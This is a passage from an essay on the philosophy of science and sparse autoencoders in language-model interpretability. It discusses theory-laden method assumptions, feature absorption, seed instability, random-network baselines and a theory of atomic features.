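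Andrews is more persuasive about the harm of believing that a method assumes nothing. People who believe this have no reason to check the method's assumptions, and they may mistake an artefact of the method for a discovery. Users of SAEs run the same risk, since a long list of named latents also looks as if it came straight from the data.

### Classification as theory

Leonelli argues in *Philosophy of Biology* that labeling data involves theory. Biologists pool results from many laboratories in shared databases, and they have to agree on terms so that others can search the results. Contributors to one of these databases, the Gene Ontology, have argued at length over how to define "pathogen" and "metabolism". The definitions they choose determine which results a later search will bring together. Leonelli regards such networks of terms as theories because scientists use them to guide their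 reasoning and revise them after new discoveries. She adds that the terms do not settle in advance what the research will find.

Labels affect which latents people find, although they come after training and so cannot affect which latents an SAE returns. Someone who searches 34 million latents for "deception" will see the ones that a language model described in similar words, and may miss a more important latent with a different label.

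### Between testing and exploring

Historians and philosophers of science have long studied experiments that do not test a theory. In exploratory experimentation, researchers vary the conditions one after another to see what makes a difference. Pietsch considers this the same reasoning that his algorithms use, and he draws on three accounts of the role theory plays in it. Friedrich Steinle says that explorers rely on classifications and rules of thumb but not on theories about unobservable entities. Laura Franklin says that they use background knowledge but no theory of the particular thing they are studying. Kenneth Waters calls such work "theory-informed" rather than "theory-directed" because researchers use theory to set up the experiment and draw conclusions but are not trying to test or develop it.

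The study of the code-error latent was theory-informed in this sense. The researchers had no theory of how Claude 3 Sonnet represents bugs, but they used what they knew about programming to choose which conditions to vary.

Biologists have also debated whether data-driven research is proper science. Ratti (2015), in *The Context of Discovery of Data-Driven Biology*, compares it with traditional molecular biology and concludes that both have the same structure of discovery, although data-driven biologists prefer general findings and traditional ones prefer depth. He interprets genome-wide association studies, one of his examples, as eliminative inference. Researchers start with very many candidate hypotheses, use the data to discard most of them, and develop the rest into testable hypotheses about mechanisms. (Pietsch uses the similar term "eliminative induction" to mean ruling out conditions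 by varying them.) The article *Big Data Biology* (2022) likewise places data-driven studies within the ordinary search for mechanisms.

If Ratti is right, "hypothesis-free" is a misleading name for a genome scan, because researchers test a hypothesis about every variant the scan covers, without favouring any in advance. These hypotheses all follow one template, "this variant is associated with this trait", so the scan cannot find a cause that does not fit the template. An SAE also has a template, in which every candidate feature is a direction that is active on few inputs.

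Elliott, Cheruvelil and colleagues, in *Conceptions of Good Science in Our Data-Rich World*, see the dispute as an old one about the role of hypothesis testing, not just about the amount of data. They favour an iterative account of scientific method and say it is misleading to draw a sharp line between hypothesis-driven and data-intensive research, because the two are often combined in practice. The Dallas experiment supports this view, since Lindsey and colleagues tested their two hypotheses with latents that an algorithm had found without using any hypotheses.

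### What is left of the dispute

Much of the disagreement disappears once "theory" is separated into specific hypotheses, domain theory and method assumptions. Nearly everyone accepts that algorithms need method assumptions. Anderson wrote as if they did not, but the "applied mathematics" he credited with Google's success relies on many of them. Hempel held that research needs specific hypotheses. Pietsch and those who study exploratory experiments disagree, and they have the stronger case, because researchers do find things by varying conditions without a guess to test. The views on domain theory differ less than they seem to. Pietsch thinks it is needed to frame the question, and Termine and colleagues think it is needed to use the answer. Andrews thinks it is needed at every stage, but the case studies show only that it can help and that ignoring assumptions is dangerous, which is compatible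 with both of the other views.

So the strong thesis is false, but the philosophical arguments don't rule out the modest one. To find out how much domain theory researchers need, and when, we have to look at their track record. Termine and colleagues suggest something similar when they propose asking whether machine learning should use more domain theory instead of whether it can avoid it.

Separating the senses of "theory" still leaves the harder problem of where categories come from. Hempel thought that people have to invent new concepts, Pietsch requires suitable categories before the analysis starts, and Leonelli describes biologists negotiating theirs. SAEs are meant to extract categories from the data by algorithm. If an SAE's latents match features, it has done a job that all three leave to people. If they do not, even a careful experiment on the latents will vary the wrong things.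 Whether they match depends on whether activations have the structure that the SAE presupposes.

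## What assumptions are built into a sparse autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation x, a list of d numbers, into a usually much longer list z of m numbers, one for each latent, and then turns z into a copy of the activation, written x̂:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder, on the first line, subtracts b, a fixed list of d numbers, from the activation. It then multiplies the result by E, a grid with one row of d numbers per latent, to measure how well the activation lines up with each row. The numbers in c set how strong the match must be before a latent becomes active, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder, on the second line, computes Dz by scaling each latent's direction, a column of D, by that latent's number and summing the results. It then adds b back.

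Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its copy. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values multiplied by λ, a weight that the researcher chooses. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise training could double a direction's length, halve its latent's value and reduce the penalty without changing the copy.

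Many sets of directions could reconstruct the activations equally well, so the penalty is there to favour those that need little activity. But it also makes the latents' values too small. If an activation contains one feature with strength a, the latent's best value is a − λ/2, because shrinking it by that amount lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), researchers designed "gated" SAEs specifically to remove this shrinkage. The TopK design drops the penalty and instead keeps the K largest values in z, where K might be 64, and sets the rest to zero.

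A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it uses the activation at one layer to predict the output of a later one instead of copying its input, as Peng and colleagues describe. Its latents therefore stand for steps in the computation, which is why Lindsey and colleagues could build attribution graphs from them. It still predicts by adding up a few directions, so most of what follows applies to transcoders too.

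The idea comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of small image patches that could be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild pieces of nature photographs. The patches they found were short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that certain cells in the visual cortex respond to. Their method, sparse coding, searches for the best z for each image separately. An SAE's encoder replaces that search with a single quick estimate, which makes it practical to process billions of activations. Olshausen and Field could compare their result with what biologists already knew about those cells, but nobody has a list of a language model's features to compare the latents with.

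### Directions and curves

The decoder can only add up directions, so it suits a model that satisfies the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers have found that models represent many concepts as directions, but some concepts don't fit this pattern. For example, models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Placing a point on a circle takes two coordinates, so a single latent, which has only one number, can't capture a position on it.

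In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such shapes in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it texts that differed mainly in one respect, such as the day, the temperature or a colour, and the activations traced smooth curves and surfaces. When they moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers also changed gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

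An SAE could represent a curve neatly in two ways. A small group of latents could be active along the whole curve and jointly encode the position, or each latent could cover its own stretch. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs and found a mixture of the two, with far more latents than the shapes have dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some tracked the last digit and became active once a decade, while others tracked the decade.

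The SAEs still reconstructed the activations well, so they had preserved the shapes, but they did not show which latents belong together. Someone reading the list of latents would find "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" among thousands of others, with nothing to show that the days form a cycle. A researcher who increased one of these latents might also push the activation off the curve, into a state the model never normally reaches.

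Grouping latents afterwards can repair some of this. Bhalla and colleagues searched for groups of latents that switch on together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. They recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and found one they had not known about, which tracks uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider this a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

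The encoder has its own geometric assumptions, which differ between designs. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues worked them out for three common types in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025). In a ReLU SAE, a latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. The same is true of JumpReLU, a variant that also sets small positive numbers to zero. In a TopK SAE, only the K largest latents stay active, so each one is active in a set of wedges, and concepts have to differ in angle. Because K is the same for every input, a TopK SAE also assumes that all concepts are about equally complex.

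To test this, Hindupur and colleagues made clusters of artificial data to stand for concepts. They scored each latent from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning it was active on the whole cluster and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK SAEs captured 80% of a cluster's variation only when K was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

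They then designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close an activation is to a particular point. Its best latents scored 1 on both clusters in the first test, and it produced the cleanest latents on activations from an image model. But SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can split one concept into several special cases. They built the artificial clusters to expose differences between SAEs, so the results don't show how often concepts in a large language model violate each assumption. The results do show that two SAEs can miss different concepts, so choosing a design is partly a guess about the model.

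### What the penalty rewards

Sparsity presupposes that only a few features are present at once and that the sparsest description of an activation is the one the model uses. The second assumption fails in cases of feature absorption.

Let p and q be perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose p means "starts with S" and q means "is the word 'short'", so q is present only when p is. On the word "short", the activation is p + q. An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs this activation perfectly, with an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single merged latent pointing along p + q also reconstructs it perfectly, with a lower penalty of √2 (about 1.41), the length of p + q. TopK training similarly favors the merged latent, since it takes up one of the k places instead of two.

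For this to work, the "starts with S" latent must not activate on "short". The encoder can do this by taking the dot product of activations with p − q, which gives 1 when p is present alone and 0 when q is present too. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes the result as a latent for pigs and another for "mammals except pigs".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the problem and showed it on artificial data. In their data, p occurred alone in 20% of activations and together with q in another 5%. With separate latents the average cost is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, and with a merged latent it is about 0.27. The SAE they trained learned the merged version. They also prove that absorption lowers the cost for any pair of features like this. (Their proof does not fix the merged direction's length at 1, so the cost on p + q falls all the way from 2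 to 1.)

This calculation doesn't depend on how the model uses p and q. A later layer might read p alone to find the first letter of any word, and never treat p + q as a unit, but the merged latent would still give the autoencoder a lower loss.

Something like this happens in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In one SAE, latent 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". It was active on the other S words in a test prompt but not on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to that word, was active instead. Chanin and colleagues found that removing latent 1085 affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent. When they first took the "starts with S" direction out of latent 1085, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. So the model was relying on the general direction, which the SAE had merged into the latent for "short". They found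 absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published.

This is a serious problem for anyone trying to identify the model's mechanism. An attribution graph built from these latents would suggest that the model had memorised the spelling of "short" separately, when it was actually using the same direction as for other words that start with S.

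A large penalty on active latents can also erase distinctions. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens in a model where apple, banana and pear share a "fruit" direction and each adds a direction of its own with strength α. (They call this absorption too, although here the specific latents disappear.) Suppose k of the fruits are present and each active latent adds λ to the loss. Separate latents for the fruits add λk and leave no error. One "fruit" latent adds only λ but leaves an error of α²k, so it gives a lower total loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With three fruits present and α = ½, the threshold is 0.375. An SAE can also mix the two strategies, so real dictionaries are less tidy, but the researcher's choice of λ can still determine how fine the categories are.

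### How many latents, and how many at once?

Choosing m, the size of the dictionary, means guessing how many features the model has. If the guess is too low, correlated features get mixed together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on data with two features, the second of which appeared only alongside the first. The latent pointed mostly along the first feature, with about a quarter as much of the second mixed in, though ideally it would have represented only the first. When the two features tended not to appear together, the latent included a negative amount of the second. Both mixtures reduce the squared error, because getting two features slightly wrong adds less to it than missing one completely.

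A larger dictionary reduces this mixing but makes absorption worse. On Gemma-2-2B, the mixing fell sharply as the researchers increased the number of latents from 128 to 65,536, though it never reached zero.

The number of latents active at once matters just as much. Researchers often treat it as a matter of taste, and compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that this comparison can pick the wrong SAE. They made data from 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with 11 active latents found all the features. An SAE with 5 active latents mixed features together in every latent, but its average reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit. Researchers comparing reconstruction at that limit would therefore have rejected the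 true features. Too many active latents did less damage, since an SAE with 18 still got many features right.

Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking at how much the latents' directions overlap, because latents that mix the same features point in similar directions. For two small language models, this method gave an estimate of about 200 active latents, and SAEs with about that many were also the best at detecting known concepts. Many published SAEs use fewer than 100. The test is better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one, but it doesn't require knowing what the features are.

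### Text, layer and names

An SAE can only find features that its training text activates in the model. In examples listed by Peng and colleagues, news headlines produced latents for protests and for cats, speeches in the US Congress produced latents for postal reform and the national debt, and general text produced one for the Byzantine Empire. A rare feature contributes little to the total error, so the SAE may never learn a latent for it. And if two features always occur together, the text contains no evidence that they are separate.

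A researcher who chooses a layer for an SAE assumes that the features of interest are present there and still affect the model's output. Zhang and colleagues tested whether SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small open model, reflected categories such as fruit in the way their theory predicts. The pattern was strong at layers 6 and 11, weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3, though they used different measures at layers 6 and 11, so the strengths are hard to compare. A layer can also come too late to show a feature's effect. After layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, the model has already copied a word's first letter to the end of the prompt, where it will give its answer. Changing the latents on the word itself at that point would have little effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not use them.

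Using a language model to name the latents adds a further assumption, that each latent has one meaning and that the meaning is visible in the texts that activate it. Absorption breaks this assumption. If every text that strongly activates latent 6510 contains a word starting with S, the obvious name is "words starting with S", which fits those texts but wrongly implies that the latent is active on "short". To catch the mistake, someone has to check texts where the latent should be active but isn't. Bhalla and colleagues warn that a latent covering one piece of a curve may get a spurious name, because the latent only makes sense together with its neighbours.

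### The strong feature hypothesis

In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that much work on SAEs relies on a stronger claim than its evidence supports. He distinguished the weak claim that models represent some features as directions from the "strong feature hypothesis" that a model's whole computation consists of operations on such directions, each with a single meaning that a person can understand. If the strong hypothesis were true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model, and people could check that the model was safe by reading through the catalogue. Smith thought that few researchers would defend this hypothesis outright but that many research plans depended on it.

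Smith doubts that the world divides into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three directions for colours and three for shapes. A large SAE might return nine latents, one for each combination, which would hide the fact that the model represents colour and shape separately. In the extreme case, an SAE could have one latent for every activation it was trained on, which would explain nothing.

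He also points out that a computation can have parts that correspond to nothing in the text. Many programs contain a counter that records how many times a step has run. If a model had a direction for such a counter, researchers would learn very little from the texts that activate it. To understand the direction, they would need to know what the rest of the model does with it.

His most radical argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. A chess program may choose a move because a search through thousands of positions favoured it. The program contains the positions and the final choice, but it may not represent the reason in any single place. If a language model pursued a goal in this way, there might be no "goal" latent to find.

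One reply is that there are good reasons to expect directions. A network often makes a simple yes-or-no decision based on which side of a flat boundary an activation falls on, and that boundary defines a direction. This supports the weak claim, but it does not show that everything in the network works that way. Another reply is that the hypothesis is hard to test, because a failure to find meaningful directions could mean either that they do not exist or that people cannot understand them. Smith answers that a structure would count against the hypothesis if it did a clear job in the computation but did not fit the model of separate directions. The circles may be such a structure. Bhalla and colleagues respond to them by changing the unit, so that an activation is a sum of points on a few curved shapes, the simplest of which is a direction. This keeps the assumption that activations are sums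 but drops the idea that each concept is a single direction.

Smith concedes that SAEs can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false. Finding an example of worrying behaviour requires only that some features be directions, while guaranteeing that there is none requires a complete catalogue of features. He later wrote that he should have been more confident that the hypothesis is wrong, and that SAEs are valuable for exploring models but not for finding their true variables.

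His argument is convincing against the hope that a catalogue could be a complete explanation. It is weaker against the more modest thesis that researchers can find some mechanisms without guessing the parts in advance. But a latent for Arabic text does not explain how the model recognises Arabic, so researchers still have to work out what activates the latent and what depends on it.

### Which kind of theory does the method avoid?

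Researchers can train an SAE without a specific hypothesis about what it will find. For example, latents led researchers to a curve along which Llama represents scientific uncertainty, and nobody had to suspect the curve existed beforehand. But training an SAE still requires method assumptions, and some of these, such as the assumption that models represent concepts as linear directions, are also domain theory. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that researchers should design SAEs around what they already know about the geometry of a model's concepts, but researchers who know nothing about that geometry can't use this advice.

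The modest thesis is compatible with all of this, provided the assumptions are close enough to the truth. Good reconstruction does not show that they are, because a wrong dictionary can reconstruct the activations more accurately than the right one. Mathematicians have proved that only one dictionary can fit the data under certain strict conditions, but real activations may not meet those conditions, and training an SAE twice on the same model does not always produce the same latents.

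## Do the learned features belong to the model or to the method?

A latent can come from the model, from the text that researchers ran through the model, or from the SAE's own settings, including its random starting values. If the latent matches a feature of the model, other SAEs trained on the same model should find it too, and an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing should not. Researchers have tested both predictions, and the early results were unfavorable to SAEs.

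### Changing the starting point

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160m. Both SAEs saw the same text in the same order, so only their seeds differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize overall cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

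Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.87 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in a second SAE responded to short runs of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have learned that the first latent existed.

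The overlap fell when the SAEs had more latents or more of them active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, which helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2 reported over 90% agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so agreement among those SAEs is weak evidence that they found real features.

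More data makes the latents more reproducible, but reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how much data is enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million activations reconstructed them nearly as well as the full SAE, but only 2% of its latents closely matched the full SAE's. At 50 million, 29% did. They also proved that the two sets of latents will eventually agree if training gets close to the best possible solution and all the best solutions contain the same latents (identifiability). Two SAEs may therefore disagree because of too little data, poor training, or several solutions that fit equally well.

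In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found signs of the last of these. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most latents came back in nearly every run or in almost none. To see which ones mattered, the researchers removed stable and unstable latents from the reconstruction, taking out four times as many unstable ones because those are active less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word predictions than removing the stable ones. Many of the unstable latents responded to fragments of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

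However, the unstable latents were not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that those from different runs filled much the same region of activation space but divided it along different directions. Suppose, for example, that some activations vary within a plane. One SAE might describe the plane by the directions north and east, and another by northeast and northwest. No latent in one SAE closely matches a latent in the other, but both pairs span the same plane. The model may well use particular directions in the region, but we cannot tell which from these SAEs.

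In a smaller experiment, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70m with three different seeds. About 64% of latents were stable when 64 were active at once, 56% when 128 were, and only 3% when 256 were, which is half the number of dimensions in the activations. A classifier using data from a single run could also predict which latents would recur, ranking a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time. The best predictor was how close a latent's direction lay to those of other latents in the same SAE. Latents with close neighbors were more stable than isolated ones, the reverse of what the researchers had expected.

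The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. This would reveal latents that depend on the random seed, but not errors that recur in every run. Absorption can be such an error, so a perfectly reproducible latent can still merge two things that the model represents separately.

### Changing the size

Researchers who hoped for a complete inventory of a model's features expected larger SAEs to get closer to it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) specified that the units of such an inventory would have to be unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further).

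"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are complete by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A transplanted latent that reduced the reconstruction error carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that increased the error duplicated information it already had. On GPT-2, an SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in an SAE half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The larger SAE's other latents mostly represented the same information as the smaller one's, sometimes splitting a general latent into specific ones and sometimes combining several latents into one.

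Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first to test whether its latents were atomic. The second SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single SAE size gives the true list of features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task.

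This is good evidence that small SAEs are incomplete. The evidence that latents are not atomic is weaker, because the second SAE also rewards sparse descriptions, and its parts captured only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. GPT-2 might have a single feature for Einstein whose direction happens to resemble those for scientists and Germany. To find out, we would have to test whether later layers respond to Einstein as a unit or to the parts separately.

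### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

A more basic test compares trained models with random ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted the latents' activity. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the random and trained versions had close scores, though for the smallest, the trained version scored higher. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers fed the model fresh noise in place of every token.

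A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the text enters a network as a sum of a few directions, x = As, where the columns of A are the directions and s lists their strengths. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces Wx = (WA)s. This changes the directions but not their strengths, so the output is still a sum of a few directions, each corresponding to the same property of the text as before. Real layers also contain steps that this calculation leaves out, though Heap and colleagues found in small artificial examples that a random network can even make its input look sparser. An SAE could therefore find meaningful latents that come from the text and not from anything the model learned.

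The latents of random and trained models did differ in kind. In random models, most responded to only one or a few tokens, regardless of layer. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet's code-error latent, which worked across programming languages, is hard to explain as a by-product of random weights. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs can learn something real from trained models, but argue that a high average score doesn't show this. Similarly, a set of genes that predicts an outcome may not be meaningful, since a random set may predict it equally well.

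Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, extended the complaint to the other standard tests. They began with artificial data whose true directions they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. Some directions appeared in one in 16 data points and others in about one in 300,000. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct number active at once. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

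Rarity is only part of the explanation. When every direction was equally common, the same three designs still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200. TopK found 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to recover them. The other designs had learned dictionaries that were wrong but reconstructed the data reasonably well.

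Nobody knows the true directions for a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues handicapped some SAEs and checked whether the usual tests would notice. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third they fixed the encoder's directions, so that chance largely decided what each latent responded to. They then compared these with a fully trained SAE in several ways:

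- **Interpretability:** how well a latent's description predicts its activity.
- **Probing:** how accurately the best single latent detects a known concept, such as positive sentiment.
- **Editing:** whether changing the latents for "Paris" can make the model place the city in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

On each of these, the best handicapped SAE came close to the trained one or beat it. The scores were 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, the best version was not the same each time, as these results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B show:

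| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The handicaps were also milder than they sound. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A "near random" decoder can therefore learn a great deal. With a random decoder, the encoder can still learn what each latent responds to, which is what the interpretability score measures. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The editing score averages success at changing one fact and at preserving others, so an edit that did nothing would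 score about 0.5. The random decoder scored 0.55, which is barely better.

The experiment therefore shows only that an SAE can easily get a respectable score on these tests without learning the right directions, not that random SAEs are as good as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues claim no more than that. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and suggest that anyone proposing a new design should first show that it clearly beats the handicapped versions.

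### Structure in the activations and structure in the model

Even a perfectly reproducible SAE might divide activations differently than the model does. Some interpretability researchers argue that this is likely, because an SAE learns from activations alone.

A network might take in two numbers and treat them as unrelated, even though they always fall on a complicated curve in the training data. The curve will show up in the network's activations, and an SAE will assign latents to stretches of it, although the network doesn't use the curve. Any large body of text contains more regularities like this than any model can have learned to use.

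A direction that the network uses can also look unremarkable. Suppose ten neurons together compute the square of a number, and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of their activations, which is close to the square. The weights that define this sum belong to the next layer, so nothing in the neurons' activity distinguishes it from other weighted sums. An SAE trained on the ten neurons would probably return several directions, none of them the square. With thousands of such computations overlapping in one layer, these directions might even seem meaningful, because each would be active on texts related to some real task.

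Researchers can test a latent by intervening on it. If changing the latent changes the output in the expected way, the model must be using something in that direction, which rules out the unused curve. But a direction that is only close to the right one would also pass this test, as would a mixture of two features.

Another reply is that dividing the features differently may do no harm. In Smith's example of coloured shapes, a researcher can get the effect of "red" by adding up the effects of all the latents for red shapes, such as "red square" and "red circle". The researcher has still learned that the model represents colours and shapes. The critics answer that the same defence would work for raw neurons, which contain all of the model's information but in an inconvenient form, and that SAEs were meant to find the convenient form. Transcoders use more information about the model, but the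 critics agree that standard ones have similar problems. A transcoder trained on a layer that only rotates the unused curve would still have latents for pieces of it.

Both sides have a point because they have different goals. "Red square" is good enough for a catalogue of what a model represents, but it may not be for a description of the model's mechanism, since the diagram would include a step that the model never performs. The critics' examples show why describing a mechanism also requires evidence about how the model uses each part, though the critics do not claim that decomposing activations is hopeless.

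### The atomic theory

The strongest reply to the results on seeds and sizes is *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026), which assumes the linear representation hypothesis and works out what SAEs should then find.

Under the postulate, every activation is exactly x = As, where A contains M fixed directions and s lists their strengths, at most K of which are above zero at once. The directions must also be distinct enough that no combination of up to 2K of them comes close to cancelling out. Each activation therefore has only one description. If As = At, then A(s − t) = 0. But s − t involves at most 2K directions, which cannot cancel, so s = t.

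That doesn't rule out another dictionary that describes the activations just as well, but their first theorem limits the alternatives. If every combination of K features can occur, with enough variety in their strengths, then no other dictionary of the same kind can describe all the activations exactly using fewer than K directions at a time. A dictionary of the same size that uses K at a time can differ only in the order of its directions. A dictionary with fewer directions must sometimes use at least 2K of them. Peng and colleagues call the directions in A atomic because of this uniqueness.

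The condition about combinations is hard to meet. The coloured shapes fail it, because nothing is both red all over and blue all over, so the theorem does not settle whether "red" or "red square" is the atom. The theorem also concerns only how activations are composed, so a model could have a unique set of atoms in this sense and still compute with something other than those atoms.

Actual SAEs are too small to hold every atom, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Peng and colleagues illustrate it with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk from their window every day. With a very small vocabulary, this person might invent the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel part of the first. The words "tree" and "sidewalk" take up no more of the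 vocabulary and describe a lone tree in one word instead of two. Optimizing even a small dictionary therefore favors the real atoms, starting with the most common ones, as long as trees sometimes appear without sidewalks.

The theorem applies to an SAE that allows the right number of active latents and whose error is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible. If such an SAE has m latents, it recovers every atom more common than a certain multiple of T(m), the combined frequency of all atoms after the m most common. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the nth most common atom falls as 1/n², an SAE with 4,096 latents is guaranteed to recover only a number of atoms proportional to the square root of 4,096, which is 64. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

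Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, so that a search engine, for example, can compare texts. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

They predicted that many latents in a small SAE would reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match at all five larger sizes. They also predicted that SAEs trained on different texts would share latents for whatever the texts had in common. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, even when one SAE was trained only on data built from Wikipedia and the other on none of it. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the match rate was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

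The boldest prediction was that general latents that disappear as an SAE grows should return when it grows further. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent responded to nearly all words starting with "a". At 2,048 latents, its closest equivalent didn't respond to most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as", which now had latents of their own. At 131,072, a general latent again responded to over 90% of the words in each group, and the specific latents remained. The temporary drop in coverage disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest ones, so the earlier splitting may have come mainly from limiting the number of active latents too strictly.

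In this view, the latents that other researchers saw splitting were mixtures of atoms. Peng and colleagues call these mixtures molecules. One latent in the 4,096-latent SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots of the *Transformers* films. The largest SAE had a separate latent for each. The Einstein latent could be another mixture.

The theorem about general and specific features avoids absorption by assuming that a specific feature is sometimes more strongly present than the general one. It therefore does not cover the earlier example of "short", where both had a strength of 1. The experiments are also limited to embedding models, which do not write text, and Peng and colleagues leave the internal layers of other language models as a next step. Matching latents could also reflect what the texts have in common, as they do in a random network, so an untrained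 embedding model would be a harder baseline than principal component analysis. Since the theorem guarantees so little, a figure of 70% is compatible with the theory but is not a precise test of it.

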